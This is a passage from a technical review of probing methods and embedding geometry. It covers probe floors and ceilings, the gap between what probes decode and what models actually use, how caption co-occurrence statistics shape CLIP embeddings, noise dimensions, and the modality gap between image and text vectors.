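where $\sigma_i^2$ is the study's sampling variance and $\tau^2$ measures how much the true effect varies between studies. The model receives the sampling variances and the studies' results, but it has to infer $\tau^2$ from how widely the results scatter. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight. The simple input *O* contained only the sampling variances, and the full input *I* added the results. Because the data were simulated, Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly.

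Garg then tested the largest model on data in which sampling noise was much more important than in training:

| | Data like the training data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Recovered share | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and its ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 because the noise made $\tau^2$ harder to infer from the results. The recovered share was (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 before the change and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 after it, so the drop in R² does not show that the model's representation deteriorated.

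Headroom can also shrink because the floor rises. Raising $\tau^2$ from 0 to 0.3 cuts a study's weight from 10 to 2.5 if its sampling variance is 0.1, but only from 1 to 0.77 if its sampling variance is 1. The sampling variances alone therefore predict the weights better in noisy data, which raises the floor. Here it rose by only 0.08.

The recovered share can stay stable while the model's predictions get worse. Here, prediction error rose by a factor of 12 to 15 and ended at more than twice the error of an ideal estimator that knows $\tau^2$.

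### Spelling as a floor

Garg also applied the method to Gurnee and Tegmark's published scores. The simple input was the spelling of each name, represented by counts of all runs of two to four characters. Spelling contains clues such as the language of a name or a borough written into it. The true ceiling is unknown, because predicting a city's location from its name requires outside knowledge, so Garg set it to 1:

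| Dataset | Spelling floor | Probe's R², Llama-2 7B / 70B | Recovered share, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

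The New York City scores provide no evidence of a map beyond what can be predicted from the names, but the world and US scores are well above their floors. The recovered shares are approximate. Setting the ceiling to 1 can make them too low, and a better method of predicting from spelling would raise the floor and reduce them.

Predictions from spelling scored at least as high as those from Barenholtz's averaged word vectors, which reached at most 0.59 on world places and 0.57 on historical figures. The comparison is not exact, because Garg picked the best of several linear and nonlinear predictors and Barenholtz used only ridge regression. Still, it suggests that some of the information about a place in averaged word vectors is also in the letters of its name.

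With spelling as the floor and a ceiling of 1, Llama-2-7B recovers 70% of the headroom on world places and 46% on historical figures. With Barenholtz's entity vectors as the floor and the same ceiling, it recovers about 50% and 10%. These vectors are not a floor in Garg's strict sense, because they contain knowledge from Wikipedia that is not in the name. The two results are compatible, because Llama-2 adds a great deal of information that is not in the spelling, and static word associations also provide much of it.

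The same approach changes how to interpret the well-known probes of the Othello model. In Garg's test, a linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty reached 74% accuracy. A predictor that tracked who had placed each disc but ignored all later flips reached 80%, so the probe's score is no evidence that the model tracks flips. When discs were labelled by whether they belonged to the player about to move, the predictor that ignored flips reached 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, so the model clearly does track flips in that form.

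Probes for whether a statement is true also did well when the wording could not help. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, a predictor based on wording scored at chance (49%), while the published probes reached 97%. Word counts can serve as a similar baseline for probes on CLIP's caption vectors.

### Readable information that a model does not use

A probe can score far above its floor even if the model doesn't use the information. Several studies have tested whether a model uses it by changing the model's internal vectors or by comparing a probe's predictions with the model's own answers.

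Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on a single unit in Llama-2-7B whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing its activity at different values changed the model's predictions of the decade in which a famous song, film and book came out. Tehenan and colleagues used the spatial directions found by their probes to edit a model's vectors just before it answered where an object was. The answer changed as intended in 74.3% of cases, including all 100 for "above" and all 100 for "below". In these examples, the models appear to use at least some of the information about dates and positions.

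Other models give wrong answers even when a probe can recover the right ones. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a model's final layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials that the model got wrong. The task had about 50 possible answers, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) found a similar gap in eight language models. They gave each model a text description of a technical drawing and asked it to choose the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, from eight options. They scored the answers by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and averaged the scores over the options. Linear probes scored 0.68 to 0.73, while the models' answers scored 0.03 to 0.34. Mistral-7B chose "coincident" 99.8% of the time.

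The probe scores passed several of the checks described above. They were far higher than the scores of probes trained on shuffled labels, and higher than the 0.48 to 0.55 that probes reached on untrained models. Correcting for each model's preference for certain answers raised the model's own score to at most 0.38, so this preference explains only part of the gap between the model's score and the probe's.

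The probes had one advantage, because they learned from labelled examples and the models were given none. When Liang and colleagues gave both the same 400 examples, lightly fine-tuned versions of three models scored 0.64 to 0.70 and the probes scored 0.61 to 0.63. This removed the gap, but fine-tuning may also have changed the models' representations, so the result does not prove that the models had only lacked a way to express what they already represented.

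A probe can also rely on different features than the model does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was told to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's vectors into thousands of features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and again by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

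Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own output about five times as much as removing the shared ones.

The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%. Some features that ranked high only for the probe may therefore affect the model's answers too.

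## How caption statistics shape CLIP embeddings

The geometry of word2vec follows from a table of how often words occur together. CLIP's training data can be described by a similar table, with images as rows, captions as columns, and the probability that each image and caption form a pair as entries. The theory for CLIP resembles the one for word2vec but requires stronger simplifying assumptions. Most of the evidence from trained models concerns a related statistic, how often two words appear in the same caption.

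### The image–caption table

Take a dataset with equal numbers of photos of labradors, corgis, tabbies and Siamese cats. Half the photos have a caption that names the breed, a quarter have "dog" or "cat", and a quarter have "animal". The following table divides the probability of each pairing by the probability that chance would give it:

| Photo | "labrador" | "corgi" | "dog" | "cat" | "animal" |
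|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Corgi | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tabby or Siamese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The first entry is 4 because "labrador" makes up an eighth of all captions but half of the captions on labrador photos.

These ratios are what CLIP needs for its training task. Suppose a batch contains a labrador photo and the captions "labrador" and "animal", one of which belongs to the photo. The ratios are 4 and 1, so the odds are four to one in favour of "labrador". CLIP's loss converts similarities into odds by exponentiating them, so the best similarity is the logarithm of the ratio, which is the PMI of the image and the caption:

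$$\frac{s(x,y)}{\tau}=\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}+\text{constant}$$

Here *s* is the cosine similarity of image *x* and caption *y*, and τ is the temperature. The result assumes very large batches and encoders that can produce any similarity. Levy and Goldberg's formula for word2vec has the same form, with −log *k* as the constant.

Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) point out in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* that encoders that output *d*-dimensional vectors can match a PMI table exactly only if the table's rank is at most *d* + 1, and that the rank for real images and captions is probably far higher. They trained a variant of CLIP that represents each input by a set of weighted vectors and can, in theory, approximate any PMI table. With 3 million training pairs, the average accuracy of linear probes on 13 image datasets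 rose from 67.0% to 69.0%. With 12 million pairs, it rose from 77.9% to 79.1%. These small gains suggest that the rank limit does little harm to ordinary image classification.

### Contrastive loss as matrix factorisation

For word2vec-type models, Karkada and colleagues could say which patterns in the table survive in short vectors. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, derived a similar result for images and captions by replacing CLIP's loss with a simpler one:

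$$L=-2\,\mathbb E_{\text{pairs}}\big[f(x)\cdot g(y)\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{random}}\big[(f(x)\cdot g(y))^2\big]$$

where *f* and *g* are the image and text encoders. The first term rewards high dot products for real pairs. The second penalises large dot products for images and captions drawn independently. Completing the square shows that, apart from a constant, this loss equals

$$\sum_{x,y}P(x)P(y)\left(\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}-f(x)\cdot g(y)\right)^2$$

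Training therefore fits the dot products to the table of ratios by least squares, with more weight on common images and captions. The best fit keeps the table's strongest singular modes. These are the counterpart of eigenmodes for a table whose rows and columns represent different things, and each one pairs a pattern across images with a pattern across captions.

The pet photos have four modes, with strengths 1, 0.87, 0.71 and 0.71. The first is the same for every photo, the second separates dogs from cats, and the last two separate the breeds within each species. One set of vectors that fits the table exactly is:

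| | Vector |
|---|---|
| Labrador photo, and the caption "labrador" | (1, 1, 1.41, 0) |
| Corgi photo, and the caption "corgi" | (1, 1, −1.41, 0) |
| The caption "dog" | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| The caption "animal" | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

The labrador photo has a dot product of 4 with "labrador", 2 with "dog", 1 with "animal" and 0 with "corgi", matching the table of ratios. In this solution, each caption's vector is the average of its photos' vectors, so the vector for "dog" is the average of those for the labrador and corgi photos. A two-dimensional embedding keeps only the first two coordinates, which separate dogs from cats but give labradors and corgis identical vectors. The leading coordinates encode broad distinctions, as Nava and Wyart also found for words.

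Zhang and colleagues also proved that CLIP's image vectors are the same, up to scaling and rotation, as those learned by training only on images and treating two images as a pair when they share a caption. Captions can therefore bring together photos that look quite different. To test whether such pairs are useful in practice, they added pairs of images that CLIP rated as similar to the training of SimCLR, a method that learns from images alone by matching altered copies of the same picture. Linear probe accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 image classes, rose from 61.2% to 67.4%. Some of this gain may come from CLIP's training data, which was far larger than SimCLR's, rather than from captions.

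The derivation makes three assumptions that matter for CLIP. It assumes that the encoders can assign any vector to any input, that the vectors can have any length, and that the loss is the simpler one, which fits the raw ratios. CLIP's loss fits their logarithms. For words, Korchinski and colleagues found that this difference affects which modes are strong, so the modes of the simpler loss are only a guide to CLIP's.

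The first assumption causes the most trouble. If every image has a caption that no other image shares, each row and each column of the table has a single nonzero entry. All the modes are then equally strong, and the table contains no information about which images are alike. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the error of a linear probe shows the problem. Its main term is

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\sigma_{d+1}^2}$$

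where α is the share of pairs in which image and caption belong to different classes, and $\sigma_{d+1}$ is the strength of the strongest mode left out. With unique captions $\sigma_{d+1}$ is 1, and the bound becomes infinite.

Web captions are often unique, so much of the useful structure must come from encoders that give similar vectors to similar inputs, such as "my dog on the beach" and "our dog by the sea". *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph* (2023), which treats CLIP as clustering a network of images and texts, likewise notes that CLIP's encoders have good prior knowledge of the data. Word2vec doesn't rely on this, because each word recurs many times in the corpus.

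A second derivation keeps CLIP's own loss but restricts the encoders to linear maps. Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data*, showed that each training step then moves the encoders towards the strongest singular modes of the matrix

$$S=\frac1n\sum_i\beta_i\,x_i\tilde x_i^\top-\frac1n\sum_{i\ne j}\beta_{ij}\,x_i\tilde x_j^\top$$

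where $x_i$ and $\tilde x_i$ are the input features of image *i* and its caption. The first sum covers real pairs and the second mismatched ones. This matrix measures which image features go with which text features, so it can contain structure even if no caption repeats. But the weights β depend on the current encoders, so the target changes during training, whereas $M^\star$ stays fixed.

### Unusual pairs of objects

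Nobody can count the full image–caption table for a web dataset, so empirical studies use the words in captions as a proxy. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million image–text pairs. They kept the 21,718 words that occurred more than 10,000 times and calculated the PMI of every pair of these words. They tested whether CLIP recognises an object less reliably when it appears beside another object that is rarely mentioned in the same caption.

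The main test used 200,000 word pairs, each made up of an ImageNet class and an accessory. For each pair, a language model wrote a caption and an image generator made a picture from it. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was then tested on identifying the ImageNet class in the picture. In one example, it correctly classified a loudspeaker beside a cable but labelled a loudspeaker with butter melting on it as a joystick.

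Accuracy rose steadily with PMI (r = 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%. A correlation this high must describe average accuracy over groups of images, since each individual answer is either right or wrong. PMI predicts individual answers much less well. Larger models narrowed the gap only slightly, from 14.8 points in the smallest of four models to 13.4 in the largest.

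Qu and Xie used PMI instead of raw counts because CLIP recognises common objects more easily, and rare pairs often contain rare objects. PMI corrects for the frequencies of the two words, so a pair of common words can still have a low PMI.

Pairs that never share a caption would have a PMI of minus infinity, so Qu and Xie added a small constant to the counts. Among these pairs, those made of the most common words have the lowest PMI, because they would share the most captions by chance. Rare words therefore can't explain the low accuracy at the lowest PMI values.

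The image generator may draw unusual combinations badly, which could still explain some of the effect. Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of accessories onto real ImageNet photos, at random positions and at no more than a tenth of the photo's size. The correlation was weaker (r = 0.75), but the gap was still 10 points. Because the main object was now always a real photograph, this is better evidence that the accessory affects the answer.

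This is roughly what the PMI formula predicts. If CLIP's similarities approximate the PMI of images and captions, adding an accessory to a photo should raise the photo's similarity to captions that often mention the accessory. Adding a cable should then raise its similarity to the caption "loudspeaker", and adding butter should raise its similarity to captions about food. However, the experiments measure only the final answer and do not show whether a probe could read the right object from the image vector.

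Changing the training data can remove most of the effect, but only for images similar to the new data. Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photos with pasted accessories, and the gap on new photos of the same kind fell from 10 points to 1. But on the generated images, the relation between PMI and accuracy hardly changed.

They found similar correlations in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures by feeding CLIP's image vectors into a language model:

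| Test | Correlation with PMI | Gap between top and bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | 0.70 | 15 points |
| Open questions about images (VQAv2) | 0.62 | 15 points |
| Yes/no questions about images (VQAv2) | 0.80 | 4 points |

These figures are for a version built on the LAION-trained CLIP, with PMI averaged over all pairs of words in the question and the answer. The version built on OpenAI's CLIP had gaps of 10 points on TextVQA and 13 on open questions, although the PMI values still came from LAION. Qu and Xie attribute the pattern to CLIP. But LLaVA's language model has also learned which words go together, and it is hard to tell which part is responsible without a comparison that changes only one of them. Either part could also explain why, when the correct answer was "yes", LLaVA gave it more often if the words in the question had a high PMI.

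In a later study, *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured co-occurrence in pictures instead of captions. They used COCO, a collection of photos with labels for 80 kinds of object. For each kind, they compared photos showing it with its typical companions to photos showing it with unusual ones. CLIP scored 9.5 points lower on the unusual photos than on the typical ones. The gap was 11.0 points for OpenCLIP, which was trained on about five times as many image-caption pairs.

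DINOv3, which learns from images without captions, had a gap of 8.6 points on a different measure, so the effect may not require captions. However, the linear probe applied to DINOv3's vectors was trained on COCO photos and could have picked up the bias from them.

Gairola and colleagues also checked whether generated images of strange combinations are harder to recognise. People found the main object in 98.3% of scenes that showed it alone and in 97.3% of scenes with objects that never occur beside it in COCO. The accuracy of a fine-tuned DINOv3 model fell from 98% to 67%. When its training photos included extra objects pasted in at random, its accuracy fell only from 100% to 96%. This is the most direct evidence that co-occurrence in the training images causes such errors, although it comes from an image classifier, not CLIP.

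### Combinations absent from training

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict these findings. When asked to find the photo that matches a caption, CLIP models did about as well on test items whose combination of objects never occurred in their training data as on familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted success, so one rare object was enough to lower the score. Merullo and colleagues' language models depended much more on how often two items appeared together.

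The two CLIP results are compatible, because a combination can be absent from the training data without having a low PMI. If two objects each appear in one of every 10,000 captions, we would expect only 0.03 captions in a dataset of 3 million to mention both by chance, so finding none is not evidence of a low PMI. Wiedemer and colleagues also counted a combination as new if its objects never all occurred together, even if some pairs of them did.

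The tasks also differ. In retrieval, both objects help identify the right photo, so a model can succeed by recognising each separately. Only one object determines the correct answer in Qu and Xie's test, and the other can mislead the model. CLIP can apparently recognise objects in new combinations and still let one object influence how it names another.

### How text acquires a hierarchy from images

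Co-occurrence also helps to explain why CLIP places "labrador" nearer to "dog" than to "cat". Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, call this property hierarchical angular separation. A set of concept vectors has it if every concept *u* that has concepts below it satisfies

$$\cos(h_u,h_v)>\cos(h_u,h_w)$$

for every concept *v* below *u* and every concept *w* on another branch. Concepts above *u* do not count as other branches.

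The violation rate measures how far real vectors depart from this order. It is the share of concepts on other branches that are at least as similar to *u* as the least similar concept below *u*. Suppose "dog" has a similarity of 0.8 to "labrador" and 0.6 to "corgi". If its similarities to four concepts on other branches are 0.65, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, only the first violates the order, and the rate is 25%. Nguyen and colleagues used a percentile instead of the least similar concept so that one outlier would not dominate the result.

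They measured the rate for ImageNet classes arranged in the WordNet hierarchy. On the image side, each concept's vector was the average over its photos. For comparison, they repeated the measurement with the hierarchy shuffled:

| Image vectors | Violation rate | With shuffled hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained CLIP encoder | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Trained CLIP | 2.95% | 32.9% |
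| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

Raw pixels already follow the hierarchy to some extent, and an untrained encoder roughly preserves this order. Training strengthens it considerably. The shuffled rate also falls with training, so part of the drop from 27.9% to 2.95% is unrelated to the hierarchy. But the rate is less than a tenth of the shuffled rate after training, compared with about half before.

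Averaging creates some of this order by itself. If ten breeds had unrelated random vectors, their average would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.32 to each of them and about zero to everything else. The random vectors in the last row do not show this effect because each concept, broad or narrow, has its own random vector. The rates for raw pixels and the untrained encoder are therefore weaker evidence of a hierarchy in the pictures than they appear.

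For text, Nguyen and colleagues could encode each concept's name directly. An untrained text encoder often violated the order at every level of the hierarchy, while the trained encoders rarely did, so the text vectors must acquire the order in training.

In the pet example, the caption "labrador" appears only with labradors, while "dog" appears with labradors, corgis and other breeds. Under the proposed mechanism, training pulls the text vector for "dog" towards the average of all these photos. Since the average dog photo is more similar to a labrador than to a cat, the vector for "dog" ends up more similar to "labrador" than to "cat".

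The proof gives the text vector of concept *k* in a simplified model of CLIP's loss. Up to a small error and a positive factor, it is

$$a_k\propto\mu_k-\left(\frac12+\frac{N}{2MN_k}\right)\mu$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average vector of the images with caption *k*, μ is the average of all images, *N* is the number of images, *M* the number of concepts and $N_k$ the number of images with caption *k*. A caption of average frequency subtracts the overall average once. One that is ten times rarer subtracts it 5.5 times. Unless the overall average is close to zero, the vectors of rare captions would therefore point in similar directions, whatever they mean. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the subtracted part to be small. The subtraction also pushes text away from images, which Nguyen and colleagues suggest as one source of the modality gap.

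Under these conditions, the violation rate of the text vectors is at most that of the image vectors, counting near-violations as violations. The proof simplifies CLIP in several ways:

- The image vectors stay fixed, and each concept has a text vector that training can move freely, with no text encoder.
- Each image has one caption, which names either its own narrowest class or a broader one above it.
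- Each caption covers all the classes below it equally, and the vector of a broad concept is exactly the average of theirs.
- A penalty on long vectors replaces CLIP's scaling to length 1, and for CLIP's type of loss the penalty has to be strong.

In simulations, the order also carried over to text when the penalties were much weaker. It depended on which images were paired with which captions. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled which images carried the broader captions but kept each caption's frequency, violations rose substantially. These simulations support the mechanism but can't show how much it contributes in real CLIP, where both encoders learn at once and captions contain many words. The text encoder might also learn part of the hierarchy from word co-occurrence within captions, as word2vec does.

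The model also predicts that concepts that never appear in a caption all get the same text vector, however different their images are. The distinction between these concepts is then missing from the text vectors, though the image vectors still contain it.

### Removable dimensions

If CLIP's embeddings resemble those of a factorised table, some of their dimensions should be much weaker than others. In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) looked for such dimensions in the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the embeddings vary together. They computed one matrix from about 1.4 million images and another from a million captions, then averaged the two. The eigenvalues of the average measure how much the embeddings vary along each direction.

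In every model they tested, the eigenvalues dropped sharply beyond a certain point. They called the directions past it noise, removed them from the vectors, and measured how often the right ImageNet class was among CLIP's top five guesses:

| Model | Directions removed | Accuracy before | After | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 14 of 512 | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
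| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 164 of 768 | 91.2% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 405 of 1,024 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.9% |

Each removed direction accounts for less than 0.025% of the total variance. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the 164 directions make up 21% of the dimensions but account for at most about 4% of the variance, which helps explain why removing them barely changes cosine similarities.

Weak modes in word embeddings are not always noise. A contrast between "daisy" and "poppy" is weak because it involves few words. Some of CLIP's removed directions may be weak for the same reason. The images that stood out most along them were mainly placeholders for missing pictures. When the image data came only from ImageNet, many of the images that stood out were from Marvel films released after ImageNet was published. A dataset without such films varies little along a direction that distinguishes them, so whether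 that direction counts as noise depends partly on the data used to measure it.

The accuracy test could easily miss such losses, because a top-five score on 1,000 common classes depends mostly on broad distinctions. A linear probe can amplify a weak direction if the probe has enough examples. A better test of whether the removed directions contain useful information would be to train probes on them for rare or fine-grained properties.

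The comparison with word embeddings is also limited because CLIP's covariance spectrum cannot be read directly as a list of mode strengths. In Karkada and colleagues' model, the variance along a direction reflects the strength of a mode in the co-occurrence table. For images and captions, the factorisation fixes only the dot products between image and caption embeddings, so a coordinate can be larger in the images if it is smaller in the captions. In the pet example, the coordinates that separate species and breeds all have a variance of 1 across the photos, although the modes have different strengths.

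The spare dimensions may exist because images and captions share only limited information. According to the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), Rahman and others proved that the best solutions for CLIP's type of loss use only as many dimensions as this shared information needs, provided that the encoders are flexible enough and a perfect alignment of images and captions exists. This seems to conflict with Uesaka and colleagues' argument that CLIP has too few dimensions to match the PMI table, but real captions do not allow perfect alignment because one caption can fit many different images. The full table may therefore have far more modes than CLIP has dimensions, most of them too weak or too rare for CLIP to learn.

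## The separation of image and text vectors in CLIP

CLIP's image vectors occupy one region of the shared space and its caption vectors another, and the vectors closest to a caption's are usually those of other captions. For example, a photo of a labrador and the caption "a labrador" have noticeably different vectors, although training rewards an image for being more similar to its own caption than to other captions. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first described this separation in *Mind the Gap* and named it the modality gap. They also found it in models of video, medical images and proteins.

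### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is the centroid distance, the distance between the average image vector and the average caption vector:

$$\text{gap}=\lVert\bar x-\bar y\rVert$$

All vectors have length 1 before averaging, so the distance lies between 0 and 2. For CLIP, Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 on 5,000 images and captions from COCO.

The centroid distance does not depend on which caption belongs to which image. Suppose two images have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their captions have the vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0), respectively. Both averages are zero, so the centroid distance is also zero, even though each image's vector is opposite to its caption's. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann et al., 2024) proposed a relative measure, *m*/(*m* + *w*), where *m* is the average distance between matching images and captions and *w* is the average distance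 between vectors of the same kind. This measure is 0.5 in the example and 0 when every image has the same vector as its caption.

The centroid distance also depends on how widely the vectors spread. If the image and text vectors are both widely spread, their averages are short and therefore close together, even if they point in opposite directions. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) uses the angle between the averages instead.

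The gap lies mostly along one direction. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) examined 23 combinations of model and dataset, using CLIP and SigLIP. The direction along which the combined image and text vectors varied most accounted for 94.4–99.9% of the squared centroid distance, and a vector's position along it perfectly separated images from captions. Subtracting the average image vector from the image vectors and the average text vector from the text vectors reduced the centroid distance to zero, but images and captions remained distinguishable in 21 of the 23 cases. A centroid distance of zero therefore does not mean that images and captions have the same distribution.

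### Separate starting points

The gap exists before training begins. An untrained encoder gives almost every input a similar vector, so its outputs form a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, Liang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between the vectors for different inputs. Skip-gram vectors also form a cone, but negative sampling cannot be the cause here because the encoder is untrained. They proved that when a wide layer has random weights and a common nonlinearity, its outputs are usually more similar to each other than its inputs are. CLIP's two encoders start with different random weights, which produce different cones even for the same data.

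Two versions of CLIP were trained on COCO to test how much the starting positions of the image and text vectors affect the final gap. One started with a gap of 1.19 and ended with 1.30. The other started with a gap of only 0.04, after an orthogonal transformation lined up the text vectors with the image vectors, and ended with 0.75. Starting with separate cones therefore makes the final gap larger, but training can produce a gap without them. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reached a similar conclusion after removing the separate cones and several other proposed causes, and suggested the name "contrastive gap".

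Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) used only images, with no text, in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them to match two altered copies of the same handwritten digit. The two sets of vectors overlapped at first, but at a temperature of 0.01 they separated almost immediately.

### The contrastive loss and its temperature

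CLIP's loss compares images with captions but never images with images or captions with captions. Suppose all image vectors have the same coordinate *a* in some direction, and all caption vectors have the same coordinate *b*. This direction adds *ab* to the similarity of every image-caption pair. The loss depends only on differences between these similarities, so the constant cancels and training does not push *a* and *b* together.

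Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* how training can reach this state. If image and caption vectors start in two tight, distant clusters, the first training steps mainly flatten each cluster along the line between them. Once the clusters have no spread in that direction, training aligns images and captions in all other directions and leaves the gap in place. The proof of this second stage assumes that no image or caption gets more than its share of matches, which was roughly true late in their simulations.

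A low temperature also removes much of the incentive to align matching pairs closely. CLIP's learned temperature is 0.01. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with each of the 32,767 others in the batch. Its loss is

$$\log\left(1+32{,}767\,e^{-(0.3-0.1)/0.01}\right)\approx 0.00007$$

so moving the image closer to its caption gains almost nothing. At a temperature of 1, the same similarities give a loss of 10.2, and raising the similarity with the right caption to 1 would reduce it to 9.5.

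Liang and colleagues tested the effect of temperature by shifting CLIP's trained vectors. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original gap of 0.82, and moving the image and caption vectors closer together raised it. This rise in loss gradually disappeared as they increased the temperature. Fine-tuning CLIP at temperatures of 0.1 and 1 greatly reduced or closed the gap.

### Mismatched pairs and short captions

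Wrongly ranked pairs can explain why closing the gap would make the loss worse. A loss close to zero explains only why a gap can persist. Liang and colleagues simulated six image–caption pairs on a sphere, including two images that were each closer to the other's caption. At low temperatures, the loss was lowest with a gap between images and captions. When they removed the mismatch, the loss no longer kept the images and captions apart.

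A simplified calculation shows why errors have this effect. Let every image have the coordinate *c* along the gap direction and every caption −*c*, with the other coordinates averaging zero. The centroid distance is then 2*c*. Since each vector has length 1, the similarity of an image and a caption is

$$s=-c^2+(1-c^2)\,u$$

where *u* is their cosine similarity in the remaining coordinates. A gap of 0.82 means *c* = 0.41, which shrinks all differences between similarities by 17%. If a wrong caption would otherwise beat the right one by 0.1, the loss at a temperature of 0.01 falls from about 10 to about 8.3. Pairs that CLIP ranks correctly by a wide margin lose almost nothing. The gap thus has much the same effect as a higher temperature, because it makes the model less confident.

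Short captions omit much of what an image shows. A photo may show a dog, a red ball, a beach and the time of day, while its caption mentions only the dog. The image encoder cannot predict from the photo which details the caption will include, so the image vector cannot match the caption's vector exactly. Schrodi and colleagues regard this imbalance of information as the main cause of the gap between image and text vectors.

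Schrodi and colleagues tested this idea on artificial images of digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes. They kept the images the same and varied how many attributes the captions mentioned. The gap shrank as the captions mentioned more attributes, and with complete captions training closed even a large initial gap. Models trained on 12 million real images from the web also had a larger gap when the researchers deleted half or three-quarters of each caption.

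Another of their experiments supports the comparison with temperature. They took a model trained on full captions and fine-tuned it on captions cut to a quarter of their length. The gap grew somewhat when the temperature could change, but when they froze it, the gap grew much more and the model's predictions reached a similar level of uncertainty.

### Which explanations survive

Yi and colleagues proved that the best possible solution has no gap if there is unlimited data and the encoders can place every image exactly on its caption. Restricting each kind of vector to a cone does not change this, so the cones cannot explain a gap at the optimum. But a gap remains if images and captions lie in different hyperplanes, which are subspaces with one dimension fewer than the full space. Yi and colleagues conclude that the cause is dimension collapse, in which the vectors leave some dimensions unused.

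Chowers and colleagues disagree, having found in simulations that a gap persisted even when the vectors started with equal spread in every direction. Both results can hold, because Yi and colleagues describe the best solution, while Chowers and colleagues describe where training stops. Real captions also violate the assumption of perfect alignment.

The best-supported cause of the gap is therefore the contrastive loss at a low temperature, applied to two independent encoders. Separate starting cones and incomplete captions make the gap larger. Mager and colleagues' experiment shows that neither separate cones nor captions are necessary, although its altered images, like captions, did not match perfectly. It remains unclear why the gap closed in Schrodi and colleagues' models when captions were complete but persisted between perfectly paired points in Chowers and colleagues' simulations. Differences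 in temperature or starting positions might explain this.

### Adding a constant to every vector

If the gap were only a constant shift, its effect would depend on which vectors it moves and what we compare. Let *x* be an image vector, *t* a caption vector and *g* a constant vector.

Adding *g* to every image does not affect what a linear probe can learn from images. A probe with weights *w* and intercept *b* gives

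$$w\cdot(x+g)+b=w\cdot x+(b+w\cdot g)$$

so lowering the intercept by *w*·*g* restores every prediction. The probe's R² or accuracy stays the same.

Adding *g* to every caption does not change how CLIP ranks captions for a given image, as long as nobody rescales the vectors afterwards:

$$x\cdot(t+g)=x\cdot t+x\cdot g$$

The extra term is the same for every caption. Moving all captions together therefore cannot correct CLIP's wrong choices between captions with swapped attributes.

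Adding *g* to every image can change that ranking:

$$(x+g)\cdot t=x\cdot t+g\cdot t$$

Here the extra term depends on the caption. When a search instead starts from a caption and ranks images, shifting the captions can change the ranking, but shifting the images does not.

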